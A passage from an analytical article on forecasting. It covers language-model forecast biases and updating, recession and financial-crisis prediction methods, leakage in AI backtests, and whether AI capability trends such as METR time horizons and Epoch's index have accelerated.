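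Cho and Koshiyama add a model's probabilities for success and failure and call a total above 100% optimism, but their formula measures whether the model overstates whichever event the question mentions. This is the same bias that Spiro found. A model that gives 60% for both success and failure scores +20, while a very optimistic model that gives 90% for success and 10% for failure scores zero. The bias vanished when the description stated the true probability.

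### Slow and hasty updating

Slow updating is hard to measure because researchers rarely know how much a forecast should have changed when news arrived. EvolveCast, a test that Yuan, Ding and Vlachos introduced in 2025, gives language models real news. But Lee and colleagues note that it can compare the models' revisions only with those of human forecasters.

Lee and colleagues used replays of FreeCiv games to test how models update their forecasts. They first asked for the probability of an event, then revealed a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. The correct new probability is the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only replays where the fact was true. Across 400 pairs of questions and facts, the correct probability changed by an average of 7 percentage points, while the models' forecasts changed by an average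 of 18. When the correct probability changed by more than 5 points, the models' forecasts changed in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

The models did not show inertia here, but their large revisions aren't clear evidence of overreaction, because the first forecasts were often badly wrong and a large revision might have corrected an earlier mistake. On average, the revisions made the Brier score slightly worse, by 0.002. They worsened it most when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, for example when the models were told of lost cities and had to forecast the number of cities. The revisions also weren't just random, since when the models were told only that the game had gone on, their forecasts moved by an average of 2.7 points.

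Updating is harder when a model has to decide for itself when to do it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. AI agents could search the articles published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models forecast on the first day and then skipped ahead, so the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to update. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, made the fewest revisions and performed poorly. Some agents also treated their notes from earlier days as established fact.

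GPT-5.5 did best and improved throughout. Its forecast for the election of Nepal's prime minister moved in the same direction as the betting market Polymarket, but later. Its forecasts for the Super Bowl and the run-off in Portugal's presidential election moved before the market did. Three markets are too few to show whether it is generally slow.

The software around a model made a large difference. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 did not improve over the three months with their usual software, but they did in a scaffold the researchers built, which gave the agents forecasting guidelines and made them update their notes. Whether a trained network appears to adapt can therefore depend on how a developer runs it.

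News can also move a forecast too far. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions with and without ten news extracts. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, but changed its answer when given headlines about record highs. A model got another question wrong because it treated reports that US tariffs on China might reach 150% as a final decision.

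Overall, the news had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on technology questions fell from 64% to 48%. Each category had only 25 questions, so a few answers account for these changes. But in these examples, a model that followed the headlines was treating a few days of news as a break in the trend rather than extending the old trend.

### How much can the loss function explain?

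Changing only the prompt can greatly affect some of these errors. Lee and colleagues asked eight models the same Micropolis questions in batches of different sizes. The models overestimated the probability of rare events by 15 percentage points when they answered one question at a time and by 7 points when they answered 50 together. With one question per prompt, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65, the number in the prompt's formatting example, about a quarter of the time.

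Post-training also changes a model's tendency to overstate events. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat versions, which share the same architecture and pretraining. Post-training increased this tendency by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and reduced it by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family. Developers pretrain all these models with log loss on text, so log loss cannot explain why post-training had opposite effects in the two families. It also cannot by itself explain why Llama's larger base model made worse epidemic forecasts than the smaller one.

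Log loss could still contribute to errors that all the models share, but so could their training data. Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors partly because they learn from much of the same text. Similar post-training is another possible reason, and nobody has separated the effects of the two. It is also unclear what kind of text would teach a model to continue a list of unlabelled case numbers correctly for 210 days.

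There is little sign that Brier-score rewards made models expect too much or too little change. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five rewards, training on the Brier score reduced models' tendency to overestimate how likely events were. But a Brier reward might not correct the runaway forecasts. If every training question asks whether cases will pass some plausible number, a model gets the same reward whether it puts its remaining probability on 3,000 cases or 3 billion. Merrill and colleagues warn that such training is unlikely to fix the problem and could make it worse.

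A developer could test that warning by training two copies of one model on the same growing series, rewarding one with the Brier score at a single threshold and the other with CRPS. Some of the series would have to keep growing, so that the test did not simply reward low forecasts. None of these studies ran this test, so the effect of a Brier reward on a model's upper quantiles remains unknown.

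## Use the forecasts for recessions and financial crises

Economists were failing to predict recessions long before anyone trained a neural network to forecast them. Their record shows that recessions are hard to predict even for forecasters who weren't trained with a loss function, and it provides a baseline for judging AI models.

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the "consensus", an average of private forecasts that Consensus Economics collects. They counted a year as a recession if output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). The table shows how often the consensus forecast was below zero and how much it overestimated growth in the recession years.

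| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In the spring before a recession, forecasters on average predicted growth of about 3%. They then cut their predictions repeatedly, but in April of the recession year they still expected a much milder fall than the one that came. The IMF did about as well as the consensus. It predicted six of the recessions the spring before, and its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the consensus errors.

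The same forecasters missed booms, which An and colleagues defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 points too low.

### Why economists miss recessions

Much of this record is what good forecasts of the mean would produce. Suppose growth is 4% in ordinary years and −3% in recessions. A forecaster who knows only that 12% of years are recessions would predict 3.2%. The mean falls below zero only when the chance of a recession exceeds 57%, so a forecaster who correctly saw a 50% chance would publish +0.5%, which would count as a miss in the table. To test this explanation, researchers need probabilities as well as growth forecasts. The Philadelphia Fed collects both for the United States in its Survey of Professional Forecasters.

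Forecasters may also have had too little information. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in a letter for the San Francisco Fed, say that US output might not have fallen in 2001 without the attacks of 11 September, which forecasters could not have predicted. But missing information does not explain errors that forecasters could have avoided by using indicators available at the time. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2016), in *Forecasting U.S. Recessions and Economic Activity*, cite 2009 research that found professional forecasters did not make proper use of one such indicator, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

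Another possible reason is that forecasters fear standing apart from the consensus. A forecaster who alone predicts a recession that never comes may lose more reputation than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries that found the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. Following the consensus can be sensible, though, because it contains other people's information.

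Two facts suggest that reputation is not the main cause. First, the IMF missed the same recessions, although its incentives probably differ from a private bank's. Second, forecasters who waited until they were almost certain would rarely have raised false alarms, but of the 13 recessions that the consensus predicted in April of the year before, only 5 happened. In the other 8, growth was on average 3.4 points higher than forecast, so the forecasts weren't close. Comparing the same people's public and anonymous forecasts would be a more direct test.

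Slow revision is easier to measure. If forecasters made full use of news as it arrived, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. But when the consensus moved by 1 point between October and April, it moved on average another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. Averaging across forecasters could explain some of this. If half of them respond to news in April and the other half in October, the consensus moves twice even though each forecaster moved only once. This effect can't explain the IMF's figure of 0.21, because the IMF is a single forecaster.

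In recession years, the consensus forecast fell by 2.8 points between the previous October and April. By a rough calculation, lowering the April forecast by another 35% of that amount, or 1.0 point, would have removed about half of its remaining error. The revision between April and October of the previous year was only 1.0 point, so the same correction would have removed less than a tenth of October's error. Slow revision therefore made forecasts worse once trouble had begun, but it does not explain why hardly anyone predicted a recession the spring before.

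An and colleagues found no clear evidence of slow revision when they looked at recession years separately. But nobody knew in April which years would be recessions. Even forecasts that made the best use of the available information would on average fall step by step in years that turned out to be recessions, so the result for all years is the fairer test of slow revision.

*How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, by Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa, uses data from 1989 to 2008 to test whether disagreement between forecasters reveals risks that the average forecast doesn't show. Disagreement rose during recessions, especially in poorer countries, but was not a good predictor of them. In advanced economies, it was if anything slightly lower than usual in the last three months before a recession.

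### Why recoveries look easier

Loungani and Trehan found that economists predict recoveries much better than recessions. In 26 industrialized countries, forecasts made in April of the year before were on average 3.5 points too high for recession years but only 0.1 points too high for recovery years.

Forecasters usually assume a recession will last less than a year. During 1991, for example, US growth forecasts for 1992 stayed close to 2.5%, and the economy did recover. British forecasters also expected 1992 to be a normal year, but the recession continued, which they did not realise until the middle of that year.

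Forecasting a return to normal growth therefore works well for recoveries and badly for recessions. Someone who predicted normal growth every year would also make small errors in recoveries, so those small errors are weak evidence of skill. Assuming that growth will return to normal does have some basis. Loungani and Trehan cite evidence that US recessions since the Second World War became more likely to end the longer they lasted, while expansions did not.

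### Models that switch between regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model that treats expansion and recession as two hidden regimes and infers the current one from the growth figures. Suppose growth averages 1% a quarter in expansions and −0.5% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in both. Each quarter, an expansion has a 5% chance of turning into a recession, and a recession has a 25% chance of ending.

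1. Start with the probability that the economy was in recession last quarter, say 5%.

2. Allow for a switch since then. The probability becomes 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.5%.

3. Compare the new growth figure with what each regime would produce. Growth of −0.5% is 5.8 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so multiply the odds by 5.8. The probability rises to 35%.

4. Repeat the steps next quarter. A second figure of −0.5% raises the probability to 71%.

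This is the same method as in the earlier coin example, except that the economy can also switch back. Economists choose the average growth rates, standard deviation and switching probabilities that make the past growth figures most likely, which is the same as minimising log loss.

After the second bad quarter, the model gives a 55% chance that the economy will be in recession in the next quarter. Yet its mean forecast for growth is +0.2%, because the predicted growth without a recession is larger than the predicted contraction with one.

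Hamilton's model is better at recognising a recession than at predicting one. In the example, the chance of a recession starting next quarter is 5% throughout every expansion, whether or not trouble is building up. Far ahead, the forecast returns to 17%, the long-run share of quarters in recession, regardless of current conditions. Kotchoni and Stevanovic found that regime-switching models matched past US recessions very well but performed poorly on new data. The models' growth forecasts were good one or two quarters ahead but quickly became worse beyond that.

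A model of this type is still in use. In *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, Chauvet and Piger combine monthly data on employment, industrial production, income and sales. "Smoothed" here means that the probability for each month also uses data from later months, so a chart of these probabilities looks more impressive than the figures available at the time.

### Recession warnings from the yield curve

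Forecasters use yield-curve models to look for warnings of a recession before output falls. The yield curve shows interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Long-term rates are usually higher than short-term rates, but they can fall below them (an "inverted" curve) when investors expect the central bank to cut rates, as it often does in a recession.

The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) uses the spread, which is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, to estimate the chance that the United States will be in recession twelve months later:

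probability = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In July 2026 the spread was 0.78 percentage points, which gives Φ(−1.03), or a 15.2% chance of recession in July 2027. A spread of zero would give 30%, and a spread of −1 percentage point would give 54%.

Economists fit such a model by maximum likelihood, which again means minimizing log loss. The New York Fed used data from 1959 to 2009, which cover 612 months but only eight recessions, so there is little data for fitting a more complicated model. Kotchoni and Stevanovic found that for forecasts three or more quarters ahead, a model using only the spread compared well with models that also used the central bank's interest rate and the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay.

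*How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that the spread between ten-year and one-year interest rates fell below zero before every US recession since the 1950s, and only rarely at other times. The model's estimated probability of a recession rose above 50% before each one since 1972, but economists chose the model's parameters knowing when these recessions happened. In real time, most yield-curve models had difficulty signalling the 1990 recession.

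The latest inversion has so far been a false alarm. Kamakura (2026) reports that the two-year rate stayed above the ten-year rate for 537 trading days, until August 2024, the longest such period in data going back to 1976. Liberty Street Economics also describes a model that adds recent changes in the three-month rate. That model put the chance of a recession starting within a year at 83% in late 2023 and 75% in April 2025. No recession had become apparent by November 2026, when EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported that unemployment was at its lowest in a year.

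If the two forecasts had been independent and well calibrated, the chance that no recession would follow either one would have been 0.17 × 0.25, or about 4%. They were not independent, because the same unusual conditions could mislead the model both times, so the two outcomes are weaker evidence against the model than the 4% suggests. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* mentions that international capital flows and inflation expectations may now affect the spread differently than in earlier decades, which is one possible reason for such errors.

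The model recently overestimated the probability of a recession. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that minimising an average loss makes a forecaster ignore rare, sudden changes.

Estimates from so few recessions are also very uncertain. The Liberty Street economists reshuffled the historical data to create 999 alternative histories and re-estimated their models on each one. In April 2025, the model with only the spread gave a recession probability of 51%, with a 68% interval from 39% to 64%, and the fuller model gave 75%.

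Published recession probabilities can also differ because they refer to different times. For July 2026, Furno and Giannone's *Recession Probability for the United States, Median Estimate* (2026) gives 0.05%, while the New York Fed's model gave 15.2%. Econbrowser's *US Recession Risk Dashboard* (2026) explains that Furno and Giannone estimate the chance that a recession is happening now. The New York Fed's figure is for a year later, so both could be right.

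### From a probability to an alarm

A probability of 15.2% does not by itself tell anyone whether to prepare for a recession. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to cut its orders for next year. If it cuts them and no recession comes, it loses $1 million in sales. If it doesn't and a recession comes, it is left with $8 million of unsold goods. The expected costs are:

- cut orders: 0.848 × $1 million = $0.85 million
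- keep orders: 0.152 × $8 million = $1.22 million

The manufacturer should cut its orders, even though there is an 85% chance that the cut will be unnecessary. In general, if a missed recession costs M and a false alarm costs F, acting is better when the probability of a recession is above F/(F + M). The next table shows the spread at which the New York Fed's model would trigger an alarm under this rule.

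| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability is above | Act if the spread is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.84 points |
| 3 | 25% | 0.22 points |
| 8 | 11% | 1.09 points |
| 20 | 5% | 1.79 points |

With July's spread of 0.78, raising the alarm is right for anyone who loses more than 5.6 times as much from a missed recession as from a false alarm. So the same forecast can justify opposite decisions by two businesses. A forecaster who publishes only "recession" or "no recession" has in effect chosen one ratio of these losses for everyone.

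The decision also depends on how well calibrated the model is. If the true probability were 10%, cutting orders would have an expected cost of $0.90 million and keeping them $0.80 million, so the manufacturer would make the wrong choice by relying on the model's forecast. That five-point error is small compared with the uncertainty in the Liberty Street estimates.

### Growth-at-risk

A central bank may care less about the exact chance of a recession than about how bad growth could get. Growth-at-risk models estimate this by forecasting a low quantile of growth, often the 5% quantile. A 2019 paper by Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone made the approach popular.

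The method uses a formula to forecast a quantile of growth from current growth and an index of financial conditions, which rises when borrowing becomes harder and markets become more volatile. The economist chooses the formula's coefficients to minimise quantile loss. The economist repeats this for other quantiles, and can fit a smooth distribution through them to get the probability that growth will be below zero.

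For example, suppose the fitted formulas are

- 5% quantile = −1 + 0.3 × growth − 2 × index
- median = 1 + 0.5 × growth − 0.3 × index

If growth is 2% and the index rises from −0.5 to 2, the median falls only from 2.2% to 1.4%, but the 5% quantile falls from 0.6% to −4.4%. A chart of the median alone would show a mild slowdown and miss the risk of a severe contraction. Adrian and colleagues similarly found that in US data, the lower quantiles of future growth moved a lot with financial conditions, while the upper ones were fairly stable.

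A single quantile can also stay the same when the risk changes. If an economy will either grow by 2% or shrink by 4%, the 5% quantile of growth is −4% whether the chance of a recession is 6% or 60%.

The estimates depend on very few events. Fifty years of quarterly data contain 200 observations, and only about ten should be below the 5% quantile, several of them probably from the same recession. In 2021 Christian Brownlees and André Souza tested growth-at-risk forecasts on new data for 24 OECD countries. A standard volatility model, which estimates the range of possible outcomes from the size of recent surprises, did at least as well as quantile regression with financial conditions. The financial data may therefore add little warning.

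### Early warnings of financial crises

Banking crises are rarer than recessions, but the conditions that lead to them often build up over several years. Most early-warning models estimate the probability of a crisis in the next one to three years from variables such as credit growth, house prices and foreign borrowing. Traditionally, these models use logistic regression, which adds up the weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. Machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, can also learn how the variables interact. For instance, rapid credit growth might be dangerous only when the yield curve is flat.

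Out-of-sample tests have given conflicting results on whether this helps. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England used data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016, and most of their machine-learning models predicted crises better than logistic regression. Credit growth and the slope of the yield curve were the most important predictors. In a 2019 study of advanced economies over about 45 years, Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz found that machine-learning models fitted past data very closely, but logistic regression predicted crises better when each forecast used only earlier data. Logistic regression would have given warning of the 2007–2008 crisis in many countries.

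The two teams tested their models differently. The Bank of England mainly used cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and trains on the rest, so a model can train on years after the crisis it has to predict. Beutel and colleagues trained their models only on earlier data, as a real forecaster has to. This test is stricter, but it leaves a model with few crises before 2007 to learn from, which is a bigger problem for a flexible method than for a simple one. The longer history used at the Bank of England may also have helped its machine-learning models.

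Jérémy Fouliard, Michael Howell and Hélène Rey combined many crisis models instead of choosing one, and changed the weights as new results came in. This is close to the fixed-share method described earlier. They reported that the combined model could predict most crises three years ahead on new data.

Even a good crisis model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose crises begin in 4% of years, and a model predicts 80% of them but also raises an alarm in 20% of the other years. In 1,000 years of data from many countries, it would predict 32 crises and raise 192 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be followed by a crisis. The model may still be useful if a regulator responds to alarms by asking banks to hold somewhat more capital, but not if the regulator closes them.

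### Backtests that leak the future

Economists published the forecasts in the 63-country study before the outcomes were known. Most tests of AI models on economic data are backtests, in which a recently trained model forecasts outcomes that are already known. The training data for a 2025 language model includes thousands of accounts of the 2008 crisis, so the model may be recalling what happened.

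Memorization of past events matters most when testing forecasts of sudden changes. Suppose a model makes 80 quarterly forecasts. It is off by 1 point in each of 76 ordinary quarters and by 6 points in each of the four quarters of a crisis, so its mean squared error is 2.75. If it has memorized enough about the crisis to reduce those four errors to 2 points, its mean squared error falls to 1.15, even though it is no better at forecasting.

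Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested whether that works. For each of 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, they gave three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asked them to forecast one of those figures a year ahead. They told the models the real date, but also told them not to use any knowledge from the last three years except the figures provided.

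Eliseev and Seleznev then repeated each request with the same figures and cutoff, but told the model that the date was February 2030. They collected 100 answers to each version and compared the two distributions. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times, but all three models failed this test for all three variables. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

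In the forecasts for November 2008, the models received an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%, which could suggest either a coming recession or too much inflation. With the real date, they mostly interpreted the figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. When the same figures were dated 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. DeepSeek often explained its forecast for the real date using only the figures provided, so it did not appear to be using hindsight. But its answer changed with the date, which suggests that it was also using what it knew about 2008.

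A model might respond to dates in odd ways, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared various future dates with one another. These differences were mostly much smaller than the gap between real and fake dates. Qwen's growth forecasts did change with the season, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

A model can fail this test without using knowledge of the future. In November 2008, a real forecaster would have known about the failures of large banks that autumn, and using that knowledge would break the three-year rule. The researchers read a sample of answers for two dates and found few direct references to later events. A second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, produced one clear case, in which a Qwen forecast supposedly made in August 2008 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

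All three models failed the second version too. Even if a model uses nothing from after the forecast date, a backtest can overstate how well it would forecast today, because its training data covers the policies and news of 2008 in detail but includes nothing about those of the months after its training ended. Giving the model current news would reduce this disadvantage but might not remove it.

Eliseev and Seleznev did not measure how much a model's memory improves its accuracy, and they did not test reasoning models. But their results cast doubt on any backtest that relies on telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date. One such backtest is a 2024 St. Louis Fed study, in which a language model's inflation forecasts were more accurate than professional forecasters' in most years.

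Numerical models may have a similar problem. Besides recovering from shocks faster, the time-series foundation models that Jetwiriyanon tested matched or beat classical models in both calm and volatile periods, without being fine-tuned on the series being forecast. But *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* points out that "zero-shot" means only that nobody adjusts the model's parameters for the new series. The series may still have been in the pretraining data. US unemployment and inflation data are easy to find in public collections, so a developer has to check whether the model was pretrained on them.

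The safest test uses only forecasts for dates after the model's release, but it would include few recessions. The United States has had one every 64 months on average since the Second World War, according to Liberty Street Economics, so collecting ten would take about 53 years. Using many countries helps, but less than it seems to, because a recession can hit many of them at once. In An and colleagues' data, 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009.

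Another solution is to train a series of language models, each on text from before a certain year. Eliseev and Seleznev note that researchers have done this only with models several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones. A model trained on text from before 2008 can be tested fairly on that year, but a poor result might only show that the model was too small. Removing dates and names from the data also makes recall harder, although it takes away knowledge that a real forecaster would have.

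## Use the forecasts for jumps in AI capability

Economists who forecast US recessions have data on at least eight of them, but measurements of general AI ability go back only to about 2019, and researchers disagree about how many breaks in the trend they show. This disagreement matters because if progress has been smooth, forecasters are right to extend the trend.

### Has AI progress changed speed?

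Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures of ability. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Merrill and colleagues used to rank language models. The second is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The other two are an index of several mathematics tests and an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2.

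Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a finite date. Another curve had two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the models released up to a certain date and measuring its errors on models from the next six months, so a flexible curve couldn't do well just by fitting past data closely. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

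The two straight lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML.

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index was growing by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best other models. Extending the older line to 9 June 2026 gives a forecast of about 144, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. About a quarter of this error comes from the initial jump of nearly 5 points, and the rest comes from the faster growth afterward.

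This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it sped up suddenly, because on any one measure several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. The two-line curve benefits from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models that did not exist yet. The test shows that a forecaster should start a new line after such a change, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the change.

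The date and cause are uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024 for its index, five months before the first reasoning models, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon. Around then, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so we can't tell from the timing which of these developments mattered most.

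WeirdML may differ because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. Progress was still fast, even without acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths and finds that they doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026.

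The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so reward a model automatically. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### METR's doubling time

Estimates of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles have fallen over time.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
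| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

The first estimate comes from METR (2026), which found the same long-run doubling time before and after it enlarged its task set. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the next two, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the last. A doubling time that shortens in steps like this looks at least as much like gradual acceleration as like one sudden break.

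Part of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR bases most of these on a few people's successful attempts, and for some tasks nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects every model equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and is still untested.

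Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equally large step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement. This could have made progress look too fast while models' horizons were rising to 30 minutes. It does not explain why the horizon has doubled faster since March 2025, because the best models already had a horizon of about an hour by then.

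### Is growth about to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities may already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that steepens until an inflection point and then flattens. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025.

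This result depends on the loss function. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a given percentage counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error on the horizons themselves. A 50% error is 1 minute for a model with a two-minute horizon and 60 minutes for one with a two-hour horizon, so the second counts 3,600 times as much. The curve's shape therefore depends largely on the last few models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curves fitted with different losses are not directly comparable.

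New models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling cannot be much above 4.5 hours. But Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above 4.5. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a general reason to distrust such fits: the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

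Ge and colleagues also make a broader argument that does not depend on that curve. They model an AI system's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for basic language modelling and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several sigmoids keeps growing until the last one flattens. If ability works this way, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. Anyone who extends METR's line is then implicitly forecasting more breakthroughs, and the main risk to that forecast would be a long gap without one.

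### A possible second speed-up

AI may also be accelerating its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

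METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. It also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public data are mixed on whether there has been a second speed-up. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 18 points a year, compared with 13 points a year over the previous 13 months. But no model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score by 1 September, and including the months since June lowers the rate to 13.5. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months fits better with a second speed-up.

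### Jumps that come from the benchmark

A benchmark score can jump even when ability is growing steadily. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a typical task, and the odds of success double every month. From month zero to month eight, its scores would be 1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39%, 56% and 72%. The score rises by 13 points in the first four months and 58 in the next four, and growth then slows as the score approaches 100%. A forecaster who extended the first four months of scores in a straight line would predict 27% for month eight, instead of the 72% they would get by extrapolating the odds.

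Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose about this fast in 2026. When the test launched in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Steady growth in the odds could have produced much the same scores, even though the rise looks like a sudden leap.

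The floor also hides how close a model is to success. A model that solves one task in 10,000 must double its odds almost seven times to reach 1%, but on a test with a few hundred tasks it would probably score zero, the same as a model that needs only one doubling. So a forecaster who sees only zeros has no trend to extend.

Scores also depend on the test setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A chart that mixed the two setups would show a jump of about 30 points with no change in the model.

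A test with too few hard tasks can hide a real jump in capability. In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Cotra, only 19 of the software tasks would have taken people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. If one model could do 30-hour tasks and another 100-hour tasks, both would solve nearly everything in such a set. Small analytical choices also affect estimates more when a model is near the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

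Indexes that combine many tests reduce these problems. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that the probability of solving a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Easy questions then measure weak models and hard ones measure strong models, so progress remains visible after the older tests reach their ceilings.

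Even a real jump on benchmarks may not mean a jump in useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier and harder to grade, so the benchmarks may still be accurate for the tasks they cover. But a benchmark forecast is a poor substitute for a forecast of how much research or office work AI will do.

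### What forecasters expected

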